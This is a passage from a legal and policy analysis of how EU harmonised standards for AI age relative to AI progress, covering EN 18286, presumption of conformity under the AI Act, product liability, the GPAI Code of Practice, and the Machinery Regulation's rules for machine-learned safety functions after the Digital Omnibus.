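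The standardisation request does not ask for a standard on Article 8. An authority could therefore argue that a standard on data quality, for instance, gives a presumption of conformity with Article 10 without settling whether the provider has kept up with the state of the art. The provider would answer that Article 8(1) only explains how to apply the other articles, so a standard that covers Article 10 already takes the state of the art into account. The high-risk rules do not apply yet, and no court has ruled on the question.

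### How old is a standard when it takes effect?

The Commission first requested AI standards on 22 May 2023, and the first citation, that of EN 18286, came nearly 41 months later, on 14 October 2026. That interval overstates the age of the text, because JTC 21 was still drafting for much of it. The draft went to public enquiry with its main content in place on 30 October 2025, so a better measure is the 11.5 months from then to citation.

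METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task a model completes half the time, with length measured by the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow roughly ninefold in 11.5 months.

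The ninefold difference does not show how out of date the standard is, because METR measures what the best models can do, mostly with software, and not how well anyone can test or control them. A company that ranks CVs may use a much simpler model than the best ones. The committee could also still change the enquiry draft in response to comments.

The comparison still matters where new abilities change what a safeguard has to do. A rule on human oversight may be written for software that scores each CV for a recruiter to review. If the next version searches for candidates, writes to them and conducts first interviews over several hours, a recruiter who sees only the final score will miss most of what it did. The standard also becomes more dated after citation. CEN and CENELEC normally review a standard within five years, so it can easily be in use for longer than it took to write.

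### Why process standards age more slowly

Defenders of the system can reply that EN 18286 contains little that AI progress could make obsolete. The enquiry draft, which the Greek standards body ELOT put online, has chapters on management responsibility, planning, staff competence, product development, monitoring after sale and the review of performance. They require a provider to assign responsibilities, keep records, control changes to its systems and correct faults. An annex maps the draft's clauses to those of ISO 9001:2015, a general quality standard that was ten years old when the draft appeared.

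This reply is convincing for EN 18286. A process standard stays current because it leaves the technical choices to the provider. A company that must validate its software can replace a weak test with a better one without waiting for JTC 21, but it can also keep the weak test and document it carefully. The standard therefore records good management practice, but much less of the state of the art in AI.

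Other standards need more technical detail than EN 18286. The European Commission asked for test procedures and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. For accuracy, it also asked for tools and metrics specific to certain AI systems, where justified. For cybersecurity, a list of known attacks would go out of date whenever someone found a new one. An authority would learn more about a particular product from these standards than from EN 18286, but they would need revision sooner.

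### When a cited standard is out of date

The presumption of conformity lasts in full until the Commission withdraws the standard's citation, however old the standard is. If an authority rebuts the presumption and attributes the problem to shortcomings in the standard, and the Commission finds the national measure justified, the Commission must start the objection procedure under Article 81 to review the standard itself.

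Article 82 applies when a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the company to remove the risk, and may set a deadline. It must also inform the Commission and the other Member States, and the Commission decides whether the measure is justified.

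Suppose the CV company tests for age discrimination with a method from a cited standard, and researchers later show that the method misses a bias against older women. The company still benefits from the presumption, but the authority can order it to correct the software if the authority can show that the risk exists. Article 82 therefore protects applicants from an outdated standard only after an authority has noticed and investigated the problem.

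Civil liability applies a stricter test. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Under its development-risk defence, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defective product by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The recitals refer to the most advanced level of objective knowledge accessible, not to what the manufacturer actually knew. This test is close to the highest Kalkar level, although it concerns the discovery of defects rather than the choice of precautions.

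A company could therefore follow a cited standard in full and still lose the development-risk defence because a published paper had described the defect. Member States may also exclude this defence in some cases. A separate defence covers defects that result from compliance with legal requirements, but a voluntary standard will rarely support it, since the company was free to choose another solution. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination as such, so it matters more for AI in a medical device than for a rejected job applicant, who has to rely on other laws.

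### A proposal to make standards faster

On 6 October 2026, the Commission announced a proposal to replace Regulation 1025/2012. It aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The Commission would set clearer deadlines and clarify when it may use common specifications. Companies could use interim outputs to support their claims of conformity, and other organisations could contribute standards where the need is urgent or highly specialised.

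Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, attributes the revision partly to the system's limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, and partly to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software and welcomes the proposal. The revision also has an economic motive. The Commission counts long delays in standard-setting among the ten biggest barriers in the single market, according to *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*, published by KAN, the German commission for occupational safety in standardisation.

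The headline target of an average of four years would do little for AI, because EN 18286 already took less than three and a half years from the first request to citation, although the Commission may count from a different starting point. Interim outputs could make more difference. If the Commission had been able to give legal weight to the enquiry draft, providers could have relied on it almost a year earlier, but the committee would not yet have dealt with the objections to it.

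In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, the consumer body supports focused amendments rather than an overhaul and warns that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. It also wants a permanent, multidisciplinary assessment unit inside the Commission to replace the external consultants. The AI Office already does something similar for AI standards. The Parliament and the Council still have to examine the proposed revision, so it is unlikely to help with the standards that providers need by December 2027.

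### No harmonised standards for the most advanced models

The gap is widest for general-purpose AI models, whose capabilities advance fastest. The current standardisation request does not cover them, so a developer of a large language model would have no harmonised standard to follow even if JTC 21 finished all ten subjects on time.

Developers can instead sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission has endorsed. Article 53(4) lets them rely on such a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. But according to the Commission, only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code has a recognised way to present its case but still bears the burden of proof. This has mattered more since August 2026, when the rules for these models became enforceable (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's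 going to change?*, 2026).

Like EN 18286, the code focuses partly on how a company organises itself. Commitment 8 concerns responsibility for systemic risk, meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must allocate four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. They must describe the allocation in a Safety and Security Framework, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. The report identifies the allocation of tasks as the area most in need of clarification and adds a detailed checklist for it, but completing the checklist does not give a developer a presumption of conformity.

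This helps the regulator, because developers cannot rely on a cited standard to defend an outdated safeguard. The Commission can ask for better evidence as models improve without first withdrawing a standard. But developers and the companies that build on their models have less certainty. If the CV company bases its software on a general-purpose model, harmonised standards will eventually cover the company's own testing, data and oversight, but none will specify how the developer should have tested the underlying model.

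## The same mechanism in the Machinery Regulation

Machinery makers have used harmonised standards since the first Machinery Directive of 1989. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the current Directive 2006/42/EC on 20 January 2027. The text as first published gave the date as 14 January; IBF Solutions, which sells product-safety software, lists the official correction. Manufacturers will have no transitional period in which they can choose between the two laws, according to *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers (DGUV).

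The Regulation covers machines with powered moving parts and related products such as lifting accessories and safety components. Software now counts as a safety component if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function.

### Annex III and Article 20

Annex III contains the essential health and safety requirements. Many concern physical hazards such as moving parts, vibration and overturning. Others are new, including protection against hacking and rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour", meaning behaviour that changes as the machine learns. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour develops in the intended way. Under Section 1.2.1, a self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The system must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer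 must be able to show this data to authorities for a year. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

Article 20(1) gives cited standards the same presumption of conformity as the AI Act does. The Commission can also adopt common specifications on nearly the same conditions, although only the AI Act allows them where standards do not sufficiently address fundamental rights. Under both laws, the Commission must first expect that no standard will be cited "within a reasonable period". For machinery, this period should end no later than one year after the standard's deadline, under recital 47. By that measure, the reasonable period for JTC 21's late standards would have ended on 31 August 2026. Under the recitals, the Commission should also consider whether technical complexity caused the delay, which is the reason it gives for the late AI standards.

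### General, hazard and machine standards

The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, records about 800 harmonised standards under the old Directive. Roughly half are also international standards. The harmonised standards form three layers, called types A, B and C.

Type A standards apply to all machinery. Under EN ISO 12100:2010, designers identify each hazard and estimate its risk from the severity and probability of harm. They then reduce the risk in a fixed order: first by changing the design, then by adding guards or other protective devices, and finally by warning users about any remaining risk.

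Type B standards deal with one hazard or one kind of safeguard across many machines. EN ISO 13855, for example, sets the minimum distance, S, between a protective device and the danger. The basic formula is S = K × T + C, where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the time from detection until the machine stops, and C allows for how far the person can reach in before the device responds. If someone walks at 1.6 metres per second and the machine stops half a second after detection, the distance must be at least 0.8 metres plus C.

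Type C standards cover a single kind of machine, such as industrial robots in the case of EN ISO 10218. Where EN ISO 10218 differs from a more general standard, the robot maker follows EN ISO 10218. It specifies many of the adequate measures that a robot maker would have to work out if using only the general standards.

Even in this system, standards need constant revision. By April, CEN and CENELEC had submitted 665 analyses of gaps between existing standards and the new Regulation. The Commission plans to cite many of the old standards again, with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements, such as those on AI. A robot standard could therefore give a presumption of conformity for the arm and its guards but not for a machine-learned safety function. France also objected that a draft revision of ISO 12100 would allow alternatives where physical guards are impractical, although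 the Regulation requires guards.

### What AI lacks by comparison

The distance formula assumes that the protective device will detect the person. This is easy to check for a light curtain, which stops a machine when something interrupts its beams, because a laboratory can pass a rod of known thickness through it. A camera system trained to recognise people may detect someone ten metres away but miss someone crouching behind a pallet at two metres. To test it, engineers would need an agreed set of postures, clothing, lighting and obstructions, and an agreed maximum miss rate, but no cited AI standard provides either.

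Accident records help the machinery committees find mistakes. At the April meeting, France used accident data to support a formal objection to the standard for ride-on lawnmowers, which can roll over. Member States must also send the Commission accident data every five years, and the first set was due in July 2025. However, CSIL, the contractor that analyses the data, reported inconsistent national figures and limited detail, and participants wanted to know whether the machine had caused each accident. There is no comparable body of experience for learned safety functions.

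Machinery products also change slowly enough for experience to accumulate. A metal press works much as it did when the current edition of EN ISO 12100 appeared in 2010, so designers can still learn from old accidents. By contrast, a manufacturer can replace a detection model with a software update, and the new model may fail in situations that the old one handled well.

### When a notified body must check a learned safety function

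Most manufacturers assess their own machines. Annex I of the Regulation lists the exceptions in two parts. For Part B products, which include certain presses and circular saws, a manufacturer may still assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that are specific to that category and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

A notified body must assess Part A products even if the manufacturer follows every available standard. According to the European Parliament's summary of the law, Part A has six categories, including vehicle servicing lifts and safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Part A also covers machines with such safety systems built in, but the notified body checks only those systems. If a robot maker buys a detector that has already passed this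 check, installing it does not in itself require a second check.

Lawmakers evidently trust standards more for a press than for a safety function based on machine learning. The recitals justify the stricter rule by citing such systems' opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data. The Commission may later move a category from Part A to Part B by a delegated act, a legal act that amends or supplements a law within limits the law sets. A category with a serious inherent risk belongs in Part A if, for example, standards are missing or existing methods cannot assess the risk of a new technology with enough certainty. Publishing a standard would therefore not be enough on its own to justify a move, because the uncertainty about risk assessment could remain.

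Under the AI Act, providers of biometric systems can avoid the notified body once cited standards cover Section 2. The Machinery Regulation is stricter, because following a cited standard makes the notified body's examination easier but does not replace it.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also models that a manufacturer trains and then freezes. Most machine learning systems in use are frozen.

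The wording favours the narrower reading, because recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving". But the same sentence describes that software as programmed only to perform certain automated functions, which hardly fits a neural network. A frozen network also depends on its training data and can be just as opaque as one that keeps learning, so the lawmakers' reasons for the stricter rule apply to it too.

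The answer also affects the AI Act, because under Article 6(1) an AI safety component is high-risk only if the product requires a third-party assessment. Industrial robots are not otherwise listed in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. If freezing the model takes a robot's person detector out of Part A of that annex, the robot maker can assess the machine without a third party, so the detector is not high-risk under Article 6(1).

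The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reported in November 2026 that four chapters were available, but that the drafting group had not fully approved the text on AI safety functions. Manufacturers may have to start applying the rule in January 2027 without that text.

### One robot before and after the Digital Omnibus

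In July 2026, the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in Section A products, alongside the product law. For Section B products, the product law has to incorporate those requirements. Only a few provisions of the AI Act apply directly to these products, such as the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a new rule on real-world testing.

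Suppose a company makes a robot arm that works beside people. Its cameras feed a model that recognises people and stops the arm when they come too close. The model keeps learning at the customer's factory, so it falls under Part A.

| | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| AI requirements for the detector | Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act | Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has added them |
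| When they apply | From 2 August 2027 | By 2 August 2028 |
| Outside check | Notified body, for both laws together | Notified body, for the Machinery Regulation |
| AI standards that give a presumption | Those cited under the AI Act | The same ones, until machinery has its own |
| Employer's duties as user of the AI | Article 26 of the AI Act | Not among the duties to be carried over |

The Commission must add the AI requirements by delegated acts. These acts must reflect Section 2 of the AI Act's Chapter III and its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The level of protection must be "consistent" with the AI Act, so the wording can differ. The Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act within two months, or four if either extends the period.

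Until then, safety law still applies to the robot. From 20 January 2027, the existing rules in Annex III will require its maker to control how the model evolves and to keep the detector's decision records, and a notified body will check the detector. The detailed AI duties, for example on the quality of training data, will not yet apply.

### Borrowing the AI Act's standards

Under the new Article 20(10), a high-risk AI system in machinery that complies with the relevant standards cited under the AI Act is presumed to meet the AI requirements in Annex III to the Machinery Regulation. The presumption lasts until the Commission cites standards, or adopts common specifications, for AI under that Regulation.

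For now, the robot maker can use very little from the AI standards. The only one cited, EN 18286 on quality management, contains no test of whether a camera recognises a person behind a pallet. The robot maker will benefit much more if JTC 21 finishes the standards on risk management, data and accuracy before August 2028.

Article 20(10) is also loosely drafted. Article 20(1) limits the presumption to the requirements a standard covers, but Article 20(10) has no such limit. Read literally, it could let a company that follows EN 18286 claim a presumption of conformity with all the AI requirements. Recital 42 of the Omnibus refers to standards "that cover the relevant essential requirements", so the narrower reading is more convincing. It is also unclear whether the first machinery standard on AI would end the borrowing altogether or only for the requirements it covers. If the borrowing ended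 altogether, a narrow standard could leave manufacturers with less support than before.

### Less duplication or weaker protection?

The legislature defends the move as simplification, because the two laws could overlap and machinery has its own technical character and established procedures. Small and medium-sized firms make up about 98% of the sector, and a single law is easier for them to follow. Manufacturers' associations had asked the Commission to postpone the notified-body rule for learned safety functions, but the Omnibus left that rule in place.

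The saving is probably smaller than it sounds. Before the change, one notified body could already assess the robot under both laws in a single procedure. The company will still have to meet equivalent AI requirements in another legal text.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue against the move in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. They object that workers face two years of uncertainty and that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

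The limbo is not entirely a result of the move, because the Omnibus also deferred until August 2028 the AI Act's rules for products that stayed in Section A. The Machinery Regulation's recording duty partly addresses the complaint about evidence, but it covers only self-evolving systems and gives authorities, not drivers, access to the data. A late delegated act is the greater danger. Under Section A, the AI Act's requirements would have applied automatically on the set date, but under Section B nothing replaces them if the Commission misses its deadline.

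Ståhl and Romani also fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The current definition covers it because the system is meant to prevent collisions. They argue more convincingly that responsibility must rest with those who design, make and deploy the technology. The AI Act would have required employers to tell workers and their representatives before using the robot's high-risk AI, but the Commission does not have to carry this duty over. General workplace safety law still applies to employers.

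Separate rules could also diverge over time. A supplier might sell the same person detector to robot makers and to lift manufacturers, whose products remain in Section A. If the Commission words the machinery requirements differently, the supplier may need two sets of evidence for one model, which would bring back some of the duplication the move was meant to remove.

### Standards for joint compliance

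The Omnibus also addresses duplication through Article 40(2) of the AI Act. The Commission must ask the European standards bodies "without undue delay" for documents that help companies comply with the AI Act and the product laws in Annex I together. A medical device maker, for instance, could prepare one set of tests and documents for both laws.

The duty covers both sections of Annex I, so it includes machinery. It is most directly useful for Section A products, which remain fully subject to both laws. For machinery, a joint document could show how to fit the borrowed AI standards into a risk assessment under EN ISO 12100.

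Article 40(2) sets no date for the request. It calls for harmonised standards only "as appropriate", and other documents, such as technical reports, would offer guidance but no presumption of conformity. The European Union also expects the new documents to build on standards already cited under the AI Act and the product laws. Machinery has many such standards, but AI so far has only EN 18286. Neither side has yet agreed how to test a learned person detector or how often it may miss someone, and a joint standard for the robot would need both.
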